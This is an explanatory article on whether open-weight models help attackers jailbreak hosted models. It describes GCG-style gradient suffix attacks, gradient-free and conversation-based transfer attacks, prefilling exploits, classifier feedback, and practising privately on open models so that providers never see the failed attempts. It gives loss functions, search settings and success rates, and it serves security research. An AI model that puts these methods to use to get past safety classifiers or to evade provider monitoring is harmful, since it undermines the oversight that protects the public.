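# Do open-weight models help attackers break closed AI models?

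## Open models, hosted models and the routes an attacker can take

A large language model produces text by running its input through billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets during training. Training also teaches the model to refuse some requests, such as help with writing malware. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply with such a request anyway. It may be role-play, a request disguised as a coding exercise, or a string that looks like gibberish.

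What an attacker can do depends heavily on how the developer releases the model. The weights of a hosted model stay on the developer's servers, and customers use the model through a website or a programming interface (an API). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, release their best models this way. Other developers publish the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download such an open-weight model, run it in private and alter it. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of these releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, but an attacker can do without them.

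The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence, put leading closed models less than one year ahead of leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. An open model is therefore a passable stand-in for a closed one, and the worry is that attackers will practice on open models to break closed ones. How serious this is depends on what attackers could have done without open models.

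### What a download allows

Someone who has a model's weights can compute gradients, which measure how a small change to a prompt would shift the model's answer. A program can use gradients to search for wording that makes the model more likely to comply, instead of guessing. The person can also try as many prompts as their hardware can run, and no provider sees them. If the developer ships a content filter alongside the model, the user can leave it off. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such filters trivial to disable.

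Fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples, also removes refusals cheaply. Tse and colleagues cite work in which a small number of harmful examples was enough, and the model itself could write them. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models already circulating with their safeguards trained away, so one competent team can remove the safeguards for everyone else. The largest open models, though, take serious computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which prevents most amateurs from using them.

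Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted GPT-4o model after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It cannot withdraw copies of its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

### What a hosted model exposes, and the layers behind it

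A customer of a hosted model sends text and receives text. Some interfaces offer more, such as the probability of each word or a fine-tuning service, and *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists attacks that exploit each kind of access. A visible block also gives an attacker feedback on which wording failed. Anthropic runs automated checks on every request to its Claude Fable 5 model, and a blocked request visibly falls back to a less capable model. Flagged API requests also return a reason for the refusal, according to a company statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison. The company had originally weakened its answers to one category of request without telling the user, which was less fair to honest customers, and it dropped that design after an outcry.

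OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the layers of defense behind the reply as trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption.

Refusal training is the layer of defense inside the model. On OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, the Astra model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Safeguard classifiers are separate models that screen a model's inputs or outputs and block what they classify as harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a newer kind that reads the model's internal activity and can stop an answer partway through. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through, which it calls a safety margin.

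Account enforcement works more slowly. A classifier flags each interaction it judges harmful, and automated systems look for patterns across a user's conversations. The provider can then warn, suspend or ban the user. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, with 42,000 of 398,000 appeals succeeding. Those bans cover every sort of violation, including use from unsupported regions, so the total is a poor measure of jailbreaking. Enforcement can also strengthen the other layers of defense. OpenAI makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk, so an attacker who fails often enough faces a model that is harder to jailbreak.

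### Three routes to a forbidden answer

*White-box optimization on a surrogate.* The attacker downloads an open model to stand in for the hosted one (the surrogate), uses its gradients to search for a prompt that breaks it, and sends the finished prompt to the hosted model. An attack transfers if it works on a model other than the one it was developed on. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), appends a string of filler tokens (word fragments) to the harmful request. The gradients indicate which token swaps would make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing, and the program tests a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran GCG with 20 filler tokens and 250 rounds of 512 candidates each, or 128,000 trial strings. When the search runs on a surrogate, the hosted model's provider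 sees only the finished prompt.

In *query-only automation*, a program sends prompts directly to the hosted model, reads the replies and revises the prompts. Another language model, called the attacker model, usually does the revising. In a method called PAIR, the attacker model rewrites a prompt over several rounds in response to the hosted model's replies. Another method, TAP, grows a tree of prompt variants and prunes the unpromising branches. Neither method needs gradients, but every attempt passes through the provider's classifiers.

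*Manual prompt writing.* People also write jailbreak prompts by hand and share them. Wu and colleagues cite one collection of 15,140 prompts, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks. Shared prompts become less effective over time, which is less of a problem for attackers who can invent new ones. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tried well-known persona prompts on two hosted models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The prompts did worse than asking directly, probably because developers now train models against them.

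In practice attackers mix these. A handwritten template can seed an automated search, and either can have a first trial on an open model.

### Four jobs an open model can do

Only white-box optimization strictly requires weights, but open models can help on every route. The kinds of help are worth separating because what an attacker could do without an open model differs in each case.

Open models are hard to replace as a source of gradients. Providers do not give customers gradients, so without open weights an attacker would have to train a model or steal one.

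An attacker can practice privately on an open model, discard the prompts that fail without being observed, and send only the successful ones to the hosted model. The alternative is to practice on the hosted model and get flagged, or to use a weaker hosted model with laxer enforcement. How much the practice helps depends on whether the prompts transfer, since one that fools the open model may not work on the hosted one.

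An open model can serve as the attacker model, which writes and revises the prompts. In their version of PAIR, Nguyen and colleagues used open models for both jobs, with Vicuna-13B, an older one, refining the prompts and Qwen3-30B judging the results. A hosted model could do the same work, but its refusal training may get in the way.

Finally, an attacker can use an open model instead of the hosted one. A version with the refusals removed can be asked directly, without a jailbreak. This is worthwhile only if the open model is good enough for the task, which depends on the capability lag, the time open models take to match what closed ones can do.

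### Marginal uplift

Marginal uplift is what open models add to an attacker's prospects beyond the best route available without them. In terms of cost,

marginal uplift = (cost of the cheapest workable route without open models) − (cost of the cheapest workable route with them).

A route is "workable" if it delivers an answer good enough for the attacker's purpose, and "cost" includes money, skilled labor and the consequences of getting caught. If the provider's defenses stay the same, the difference cannot fall below zero, because open models only add options. If no route works without open models, the difference has no upper limit.

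Risk assessments commonly consider how much an open model adds to what people can already get elsewhere. Tse and colleagues judge the added risk minimal if the model only replicates abilities that are already cheaply available, and they complain that most evaluations still do not measure this systematically. OpenAI tried to measure it before releasing gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares gpt-oss with three existing open models and with a version of OpenAI's hosted o3 that does not refuse requests. The o3 version served as an upper bound on what somebody could already get by jailbreaking.

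An invented example shows how much uplift can differ from success rates. An attacker wants one forbidden answer from a hosted model and has three routes. Only one of them, white-box optimization, uses an open model. The expected cost of an answer is the cost of a prompt divided by the prompt's chance of working.

| Route | Cost per prompt | Success rate | Cost per answer | Cost per answer once bans add $4.50 a prompt |
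|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box optimization | $90 | 90% | $100 | $105 |
| Query-only automation | $0.50 | 2% | $25 | $250 |
| Manual writing | $60 | 50% | $120 | $129 |

At first the attacker picks query-only automation, at $25, whether or not open models exist, so white-box optimization has no marginal uplift even though it works 90% of the time. Then the provider starts closing accounts quickly, and replacement accounts add $4.50 to the cost of each prompt. Automation becomes the worst choice because it needs an average of 50 prompts per answer. The cheapest route is now $105 with open models and $129 without them, an uplift of $24, although no success rate has changed. If an open model stripped of its refusals can also give an adequate answer for $5, the uplift rises to $124, none of which comes from jailbreaking.

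Anthropic makes a related point in its draft scale for grading jailbreaks. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, in December 2021, and no other tool could have done so, the jailbreak would have been severe. The same feat would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic's measure is slightly different because it covers what a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have, including capable open models. As open models improve, their own marginal uplift can therefore rise while the gain from jailbreaking a hosted model shrinks.

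### Why success rates from different studies do not line up

Most of the evidence on these routes consists of attack success rates, but ranking the routes by those rates rarely works. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains why in detail.

An attack's measured success depends heavily on the number of attempts counted. Some studies report the share of single attempts that succeed, and others report the share of requests for which any attempt succeeds. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1%, that is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 392. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which a method that only varied a model's sampling settings scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. The first method was allowed 392 responses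 per request, while GCG was allowed one.

Real requests differ in difficulty, so the formula only illustrates the effect, but experiments also show it. Luo and Han set a separate query limit for each family of attacks and ran the undisguised requests under every limit as a baseline. On the open model Vicuna, these undisguised requests succeeded 58% of the time with 5 tries and 98% with 80. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that rewrites requests led a science-fiction template by 32 percentage points, then trailed it by 50 after they changed the settings to allow each at most five responses.

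A person or, more often, a program then has to decide which responses count as successes. The same researchers translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of these attacks as successes, while a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were counted 2.7%. When the researchers read one model's 50 final responses, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The language model was not always the strictest judge, though. It counted 37.3% of attacks using the science-fiction template as successes, while a third judge, a trained classifier, counted none. A judge can also skew a comparison between two systems even if it is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which each system truly yields to half of all attacks and the judge is right 80%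 of the time on both. The judge reports success rates of 60% for one system and 46% for the other because its mix of false positives and false negatives differs between them.

Some requests used to test jailbreaks are not harmful. One widely cited study used 160 supposedly forbidden requests, including a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the study's ten requests on political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. They also sent the 160 requests, unaltered, 50 times each to Llama 2, an older open model, and got an 83% success rate, close to the 88% that the original study reported for its best jailbreak. Part of that 83% must reflect requests that there was little reason to refuse.

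Last, studies use the same name for different targets. OpenAI runs its published jailbreak test on the model without the classifiers that customers face. This suits a test of refusal training but understates how hard the product is to attack. In an academic study, Luo and Han worked mainly with older and smaller models because attacks on the newest hosted models almost never succeeded in pilot runs, which left too little signal to compare defenses. A high success rate in such a study may come from a model that few attackers would still target.

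## Transfer experiments: attacks built on open models and tried on closed ones

In a transfer experiment, researchers develop an attack on a model they have downloaded, send the finished attack to a hosted model and count how often it works. That count alone is weak evidence that the open model helped. It should be compared with how often the hosted model answers the same requests with no attack, and with the success rate of attacks developed without an open model. Most of the experiments below lack at least one of these comparisons.

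### How GCG works

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG. Its search for filler tokens, known together as the suffix, minimizes a quantity called the token-forcing loss:

*L*(*x*) = −log *p*(*y* | *x*) = −[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)]

Here *x* is the whole prompt, which is the request followed by the suffix. The search can change only the suffix. The attacker wants the reply to open with *y*, a sentence that agrees to help and repeats the request. The *n* tokens of *y* are *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the surrogate's reply to *x* begins with exactly those tokens. The loss *L* is zero when this probability is 100% and rises as the probability falls, to 0.7 at 50% and 4.6 at 1%.

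The attacker looks for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing to the request and repeating it. They target this opening rather than a harmful answer because they don't have the answer, and any one answer would fit only one request. A model that starts by agreeing usually goes on to comply. The opening has to repeat the request because otherwise a suffix could score well by changing the subject. For example, a model told to forget the question and tell a joke will also begin with "sure".

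Gradients make the search practical. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix allows 640,000 single-token swaps at every step. GCG uses the gradient of *L* to shortlist the 256 most promising tokens for each position. It then tests 512 swaps drawn at random from the shortlists and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

An attacker would rather have one suffix that works on many requests and many models. For this, Zou and colleagues added up the losses:

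minimize over *s*: Σₘ Σⱼ *L*ₘ(*r*ⱼ + *s*)

where *s* is the suffix, *r*ⱼ is the *j*-th of 25 training requests (each with its own agreeable opening) and *L*ₘ is the loss on surrogate *m*. The surrogates were two sizes of Vicuna and, in one run, two sizes of Guanaco, another small open model. No hosted model took part in the search.

### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues then tried the suffixes on five hosted models, using 388 requests that had played no part in the search.

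| Prompt sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request plus a handwritten instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of two suffixes built on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
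| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The first two rows are controls that many later studies omit, and they make the result convincing. An attack found on a small open model raised GPT-4's compliance from 8% to about a third. In the bottom row, the attack had more chances to succeed because each request got up to four tries, and PaLM 2 also generated eight replies per prompt. The paper's text gives 87.9% and 53.6% for the two GPT models, slightly higher than the figures in its table. Claude 2's compliance barely changed in any row.

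Zou and colleagues suggest that their suffixes may have worked so well on GPT models because Vicuna, one of the surrogates, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. If so, a surrogate trained to imitate the target is a better stand-in for it than open models in general. Transfer improved during the first half of a 500-step search and then declined while the loss on the surrogates stayed low, which suggests that the suffix was fitting quirks of the surrogates. One of the researchers also spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and got nearly all of them through.

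### Failed replications

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) soon challenged the word "universal" in the earlier paper's title. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, they moved GCG suffixes among 13 open models and found that transfer was inconsistent. The results depended heavily on how a model had been trained to refuse. Models trained to imitate good answers were easy to jailbreak, while those trained by preference optimization, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers, were very hard to jailbreak even with a suffix built directly on them. Vicuna, the main surrogate in 2023, was trained by imitation.

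Later results undercut that second finding, at least for small models. Newer optimizers succeed on 90% or more of requests when they attack Llama 2, a preference-trained model, directly. The finding about transfer has held up better, but *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* disputes it, reporting that GCG suffixes are inherently universal and transferable, even when the search used one model and one request. Both results could be right if only a few suffixes transfer well. An attacker would then have to find those few by trying suffixes on the hosted model, where the provider can see the attempts.

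*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) reports little success in transferring image attacks between more than 40 open models that accept both images and text. An image built on one model, or on several at once, broke the models it was built on but had little or no effect on others. Transfer was this weak even though images ought to suit gradient-based attacks better than text does. Pixel values vary continuously, so a program can follow the gradient directly instead of testing token swaps, and an image has far more room for an attack than 20 tokens. Partial transfer appeared only between nearly identical models, such as two versions of one model saved at different points in training, and an attacker seldom has a near-copy of the hosted model they want to break.

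### Stronger optimizers, newer targets

By 2026, optimizers had improved greatly and almost always succeeded against small open models. Their gains on hosted models were much smaller, and smaller still on newer ones.

*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in GCG's loss, which is that a surrogate may open by agreeing and then refuse or write something harmless. The method first rewards the agreeable opening and penalizes the surrogate's usual refusals. Once the opening appears, it penalizes any harmless text the surrogate has just written after it, which pushes the search toward a different continuation. Before choosing a token swap, it also discards candidates that are poorly aligned with the gradient, whereas GCG can favor a large change in somewhat the wrong direction. On Llama 2, TAO-Attack succeeded on 92% of requests, compared with 68% for I-GCG, an earlier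 refinement of GCG, and needed half as many steps.

Xu and colleagues built a single suffix on a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, using 25 requests, and sent it to four hosted models. It worked on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 30% for GCG. On GPT-4 Turbo the figures were 8% and 0%, on Gemini 1.5 Flash 6% and 4%, and on Gemini 2 Flash 4% and 0%. The better optimizer made a big difference against GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model that was already easy to jailbreak. The paper gives no success rate for the requests without a suffix, so even the low rates on the other three models may overstate the attack's effect. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 answered 8.0% of requests with no suffix.

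*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) presents RAILS, a method that swaps tokens at random and keeps the suffix that makes the agreeable opening most likely. It needs the surrogate's logits, the scores a model assigns to every possible next token, which anyone running an open model can read. RAILS can search on several unrelated models at once, even if they use different tokenizers (the schemes that split text into tokens). This is hard for GCG because its gradients are tied to one tokenizer. When the search ends, RAILS tests 100 candidate suffixes on the surrogates, checks the full replies with a classifier and sends up to 20 of the suffixes that worked to the hosted model.

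Its best result on GPT-4 Turbo was 22.0%, with Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen as surrogates. Replacing Llama 3 with Llama 2 cut this to 12.2%, but gave the best results on GPT-3.5 Turbo (82.9%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (51.2%). An attacker would not know in advance which set of surrogates suits a given target. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 41 requests, which would make the gap between 12.2% and 22.0% only four requests. The method also gets 20 tries per request, so comparing it with methods that get one is unfair. If the tries were independent, a 22% chance of at least one success in 20 would mean about 1.2% per try. Nurlanov and colleagues also quote a rate of 19.5% for GCG on GPT-4 Turbo from earlier work, well above the 0% that Xu and colleagues measured with a single suffix from a single surrogate. So the setup can matter more than the optimizer. Neither study gives a rate for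 GPT-4 Turbo with no attack.

Only one of these attacks, a recent image attack, was tried on frontier models with that control. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, designed UltraBreak to overcome the problem that Schaeffer and colleagues documented. UltraBreak randomly rotates, shifts and rescales the image during the search, so that only patterns that survive these changes remain. It also rewards replies close in meaning to the desired opening, not only replies that match it token by token. The surrogate was Qwen2-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the same finished image had to work for every request.

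This worked well on other open models. Average success on models not used in the search rose from 6% with no attack to 52% on one set of requests. The gain was moderate on small or older hosted models, from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1 nano, 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. The gain disappeared on frontier models. GPT-5 complied with 26% of requests with the image and 24% without it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 20% with the image and 30% without it.

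The frontier scores are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that the test used about 50 requests. If so, GPT-5's increase is one extra answer. The rates with no attack are probably high because the researchers left out the most harmful requests when they tested hosted models, partly to avoid having the providers block them. Without the no-attack control, a reader might have taken GPT-5's 26% as the attack's success rate.

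Cui and colleagues attribute their weak results to the size of their surrogate, which was at least ten times smaller than the frontier models. Their experiments on open models give this some support, because transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate or a smaller target. However, they tested surrogates of only 2 and 7 billion parameters and lacked the computing power for a bigger one. Much larger open models exist, and gradients from those might be more useful against hosted systems.

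### AI agents as designers of optimizers

AI agents have begun to design the algorithms that search for jailbreak prompts, rather than writing the prompts themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents a library of 33 published attack methods, a script for scoring new ones using a fixed amount of compute, and instructions to keep improving the methods.

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 worked on algorithms for forcing three small open models to output random strings of tokens. Because the strings were meaningless, an algorithm could score well only by searching efficiently, not by exploiting features of a particular kind of harmful request. The researchers then ran the best algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model hardened by its developers against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The algorithms succeeded in 100%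 of tests, compared with 82% for the best older method after thorough tuning.

The second experiment targeted gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open model from OpenAI that judges whether other models' inputs and outputs are safe. The best new algorithm got 80% of 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons past it, compared with 48% for the best published method. TAO-Attack got only 30% past it, although it had reached the lowest loss on the request used for development. Success on one model is a poor guide to success elsewhere, even for an optimizer that has access to the new target's gradients.

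The algorithm carried over here, rather than a finished prompt. Both targets were open-weight, and anyone who wants to use the algorithm on a new model still has to run it with that model's gradients. For this reason, the researchers see limited potential for high-risk misuse. The experiments show that open models are useful for inventing white-box attacks, but they provide no evidence that these attacks work on a hosted model. Safeguard classifiers are a possible exception. If a provider screened its traffic with a classifier whose weights were public, attackers could compute the classifier's gradients and run such an algorithm on it directly, even though the model behind it was closed.

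According to *Claudini*, the agents made most of their progress by recombining and tuning published methods, and they did far worse without the library of earlier attacks. Cheaper research of this kind therefore helps most on problems where existing methods nearly work. There are not yet such methods for transferring attacks to frontier models.

### Practice without gradients on gpt-oss-120b

The best transfer results on recent hosted models came from a method that uses no gradients or logits and produces readable text. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as a practice target. The attacker model, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, wrote fake conversations that lead up to a harmful request and show the assistant as having already accepted the premise. The conversations were framed as, for example, role-play or the diagnosis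 of a failed process.

After each attempt, a judge scored the practice target's reply from 0 to 5. A 4 means nearly complete instructions that a competent person could follow with modest extra research, and a 5 means a detailed guide that a novice could use. High-scoring conversations and the judge's comments became examples for the next attempt. The search made up to 100 attempts on each of 50 requests. It reached a score of at least 4 on 40% of the requests within 10 attempts and on 90% within 100.

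Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues then took 40 conversations that had scored a 5 on gpt-oss-120b and sent them, word for word, to five hosted models.

| Hosted model | Scored 4 or 5 (of 40) | Scored 5 (of 40) | Refused completely (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 28 | 7 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28 | 9 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 3 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 2 | 25 |

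With only 40 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's 70% runs from about 55% to 82%, and for Opus 4.7's 17.5% from about 9% to 32%. The difference is too large to be chance. But the results depend a good deal on the threshold for success. All 40 conversations had produced a detailed guide on gpt-oss-120b, but only 7 did on GPT-5.

These are striking results, but several features of the study make 70% hard to compare with the single-digit rates of the gradient attacks.

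The most obvious caveat is selection. The 40 conversations were all top-scoring attacks, and the search had found one for only about three quarters of the 50 requests. The remaining requests, presumably harder, were never tried on a hosted model. If they had all failed, the 28 successes against GPT-5 would come to no more than 56% of the original 50. Attackers practice in order to select the attacks that work, and for them 28 out of 40 is a fair estimate of how often a conversation with a perfect score in the search also works on GPT-5. It does not estimate the chance of getting an answer to an arbitrary harmful request.

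OpenAI also developed both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5, and attacks may transfer more easily between models with related training, as the study's tests on open models suggest. Attacks developed on the smaller gpt-oss-20b worked 24% of the time on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 6% for those developed on Llama 3.1 and 2% for Qwen3. The gap was wider when gpt-oss-20b was the target, with 72% of attacks from gpt-oss-120b working, compared with 8% from Llama and 16% from Qwen. Angell and colleagues (2025) also found better transfer between models that represent text internally in similar ways.

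A shared developer cannot be the whole explanation, because Google's Gemini 3 Flash resisted the attacks no better than GPT-5, but it does complicate the comparison with Claude. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues attribute the low success rates against Claude to Anthropic's safety training. That may well be right, but no surrogate in the study was as close to Claude as gpt-oss-120b may be to GPT-5. The 2023 experiment had the same imbalance. Its surrogate was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, and the attacks succeeded often on GPT models and almost never on Claude 2. Using an open model trained on Claude's outputs as the surrogate would test more fairly whether Claude resists transferred attacks in general or only those developed on OpenAI's models and their imitators.

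The judge may also have inflated the scores. The same model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the practice target, selected the winners and graded the hosted models' replies. If it overrates some style of answer, the search would have favored conversations that produce that style, and the hosted models' scores would have been too high. The researchers leave human checks of its grades to future work.

Finally, the study has no control on the hosted models, and its results on gpt-oss-120b show why one would help. That model gave no harmful answers when the researchers sent the benchmark's requests as written. When they sent only the last message of the invented conversation, which rewords the request, it gave harmful answers 48% of the time. The rate rose to 72% when they put the whole conversation into one message, and to 90% when they laid it out as separate turns. About half of the effect on gpt-oss-120b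 therefore came from a rewording that could have worked without the conversation. Some of the successes on GPT-5 may also have come from rewording, and a person might have achieved those without a practice model.

### Gradients or free practice?

This evidence suggests that practising on an open model in private helps against recent hosted models, but that gradients add little. RAILS provides the most direct comparison. A basic version of its method succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama 2, while GCG, which uses gradients, succeeded on 45%, a difference within the margin of error. Both had the same computing budget, suffix length and limit of one final prompt. The full version of RAILS reached 80%, a much larger gain than gradients gave. It kept a varied set of candidates instead of only the one with the lowest loss, tested them on the model and used those that produced a harmful answer from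 start to finish.

That experiment tested the attack on the same model used for practice, so it does not show that practice improves transfer. RAILS also needs logits, which hosted models provide only partially, if at all, so it would be hard to run without open weights. ContextualJailbreak needs only text replies, so an attacker could practice with it on any model whose owner did not object.

ContextualJailbreak is harder to compare with the gradient attacks across studies because they differed in several ways. It tailored a separate conversation to each request, whereas TAO-Attack and UltraBreak had to make one suffix or image work for every request. Its practice model had 120 billion parameters, and theirs had 7 billion. It also produced ordinary prose, which is harder to filter out than gibberish. When Nurlanov and colleagues tried a filter that blocks improbable text, set strictly enough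 to reject 5% of real users' prompts, GCG's success rate on Llama 2 was 14%. Any of these differences might account for part of the gap. To settle the matter, a study would need to run a gradient search and a gradient-free search on the same large open model and replay both sets of results on the same hosted model, which none of these studies did.

Even if an attack succeeds mainly because it was practised on an open model, attacking the closed model directly might work just as well. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues cite another method, Jargon, that reached a success rate of at least 90% on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash by refining its attacks on those models directly. Practising on an open model does let the attacker hide failed attempts. Up to 5,000 attempts were made on gpt-oss-120b, where no provider could see them, and each hosted model then received 40 finished prompts. This helps the attacker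 more if providers act quickly against users whose attacks fail repeatedly.

Gradients are the hardest kind of help to get without open models, but attacks built with them have achieved little against the latest hosted models. Practicing attacks on open models has been more useful, but attackers could more easily find a substitute for that. Having an open model to practice on therefore helps them less than a 70% success rate suggests, and the success rate against Claude was low.

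Larger surrogates could change this assessment. The weak results on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 come from a 7-billion-parameter surrogate, so they don't show how well attacks built on a much larger one would transfer. A TAO-Attack search takes 6 to 7 seconds a step on a single data-center processor, or a little under an hour for 500 steps, so computing time is hardly an obstacle at the present scale. Running the same search on a model the size of gpt-oss-120b would take more hardware, but a funded group could easily afford it and could also start from the better algorithms that agents have already found.

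## Experiments with automated attacks that only query the target

An attacker without a surrogate can still automate the search for a working attack, as long as the hosted model's responses show whether the search is getting closer. Researchers have built such attacks using feedback that ranges from detailed probabilities to only "blocked" or "not blocked". The search tends to need more queries when the responses reveal less.

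### What a response reveals

Token probabilities are the most useful feedback a hosted model returns. If a change to the prompt raises the chance that the reply begins by agreeing from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, the model will almost certainly still refuse, but a program that can read the probabilities can detect that the change helped.

The text of a reply gives an attacker coarser feedback, because two refusals look much alike. A judge model can still distinguish a vague answer from a specific one. The attack in *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) uses a judge to score each reply on several points, including whether it engages with the request and how specific it is, and uses the scores to guide the next revision.

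Safeguard classifiers usually reveal only whether they blocked the attempt. That is one bit of information at most, and often far less. If an attempt has probability *p* of getting through, the average information in the outcome is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The pass-or-fail result of an attempt gives the attacker an average of one bit of information when the chance of passing is 50%, but only about 0.01 bits when it is 0.1%. Against a strong classifier, nearly every attempt fails, and the attacker can't tell which failures came close. Small improvements are hard to detect even when half the attempts succeed. Telling a 55% pass rate from a 50% one, by the usual statistical standards, takes roughly 1,600 trials of each version.

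The clearest measurement of this effect comes from image recognition. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) slightly altered photographs so that a classifier would put them in a wrong category chosen in advance.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of every category | 99.2% | 11,550 |
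| Top category and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top category only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Hiding the probabilities did not stop the attack, but it then needed more than 200 times as many queries. Attacks on language models have developed similarly.

### Attacks that read probabilities

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) tested attacks on 50 harmful requests and counted a success only when GPT-4 scored the reply 10 out of 10. They wrote a prompt template by hand, then had a program make random changes to a suffix and keep those that made the model more likely to begin its reply with an agreeable word. They called the attacks adaptive because each was tailored to the model it targeted.

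The attack succeeded on 100% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o and 96% of those to GPT-4 Turbo. Much of this success came from human work on the template. The template alone succeeded on every request to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 28% of those to GPT-4 Turbo. It failed on every request to GPT-4o until the researchers rewrote it for that model, which raised the rate to 72% before any search.

Anthropic's interface gave no token probabilities, so the researchers used prefilling, a feature that at the time let customers write the opening words of Claude's reply and have the model continue from there. An attacker could therefore supply the agreeable opening that GCG has to search for. This worked on 100% of requests to every Claude model the researchers tried, although the judge counted some harmless answers from Claude 2.1 as successes.

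They also sent Claude the template with suffixes developed on GPT-4. The success rate was 100% on Claude 3 Sonnet and 96% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but zero on Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 is itself a closed model, so an attacker can sometimes use one hosted model as a stand-in for another, if the stand-in's interface reveals enough.

Providers have since removed much of this access. Anthropic's documentation warns that prefilling returns an error on models that don't support it. Those models include Claude 4.6 and later, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). OpenAI restricted its probability features in September 2023 and again in March 2024. Random variation also made the search of Andriushchenko and colleagues less efficient, because GPT-4 Turbo returned different probabilities for identical queries even at fixed settings.

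### What a surrogate adds

In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) ran similar searches with and without a surrogate. They tried to make a model output an exact harmful sentence, which is harder than getting it to comply in some form. Attacks built entirely on one Vicuna model never succeeded against another. With the same two models, the success rate rose to 38.8% when the surrogate only suggested candidates and the search chose among them using the target's probabilities.

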